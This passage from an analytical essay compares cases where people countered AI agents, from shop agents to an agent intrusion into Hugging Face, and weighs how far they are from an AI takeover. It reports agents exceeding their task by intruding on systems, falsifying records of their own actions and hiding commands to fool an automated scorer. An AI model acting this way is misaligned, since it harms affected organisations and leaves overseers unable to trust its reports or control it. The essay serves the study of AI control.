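The maintainer didn't need to know the AI's weaknesses, only to read the code and have the authority to refuse it. But a reviewer has to catch every harmful change, while an agent can try again or look for another project with a less careful maintainer. One rejection isn't enough evidence to estimate how often reviewers would catch malicious code that an agent had carefully disguised.

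### How far these cases are from a takeover

| Case | Could people try repeatedly? | Could the AI decline or change ground? | Who noticed the weakness? | Did it decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and newsroom shops | Yes, at almost no cost | It could refuse requests but not avoid customers | Employees and journalists | Yes in the newsroom, less so in the later office shop |
| Marines and the robot | They needed only one attempt | No | The Marines | Yes |
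| Decoys for AI intruders | Yes, in experiments | Only by leaving the network | Researchers | Usually, against 2024 models |
| Espionage campaign | Defenders never tried to use it | Yes, the attackers could pick other targets | Anthropic, and presumably the attackers | No, it only slowed them down |
| Hugging Face intrusion | They had several warnings | Yes, and the agents did | Investigators, afterwards | No |
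| Code maintainer | One rejection | An agent could submit code elsewhere | Nobody had to | No, the maintainer's authority did |

People won by exploiting a weakness mainly in tests that the AI had to stay in. When agents were doing real harm, people stopped them by closing accounts, replacing credentials and shutting down computers. These methods work whether or not the AI has an exploitable weakness, but they require control of something the AI needs. If an AI took that control away, people would depend more on exploits, and none of these cases tested that situation.

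The agents were not clearly superhuman either. Anthropic wrote that it wouldn't have hired the first Claudius to run a shop. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much more impressive. They found several previously unknown security flaws, but they also got in one another's way and wasted days on a false assumption. A more capable AI might make fewer such mistakes, or different ones that are harder for people to spot.

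None of the agents was trying to defeat humanity, so they didn't prepare for people to fight back. Claudius was trying to satisfy customers, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a better score. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky. They looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained a disguised command, but they were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Cotra thought they could easily have concentrated on fooling people had they tried.

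Most of the people also had several chances. The newspaper could afford to lose a PlayStation, and OpenAI could overlook two warnings and still stop its agents after the third. Against an AI that needed to succeed only once, the same responses might have been fatal. Cotra considered the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had seen six months earlier to a full takeover. Her judgment depends heavily on how quickly she expects agents to become more ambitious and better at cooperating, but she had read far more of the evidence than most people who disagree with her.

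The known cases may also overstate how well people notice intrusions, because undetected ones go unreported. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had caused similar, less serious incidents. The earliest dated from April, three months before (Willison, 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). Those agents had been acting on computers that Anthropic monitored, but it found the incidents only because another company's accident prompted it to look.
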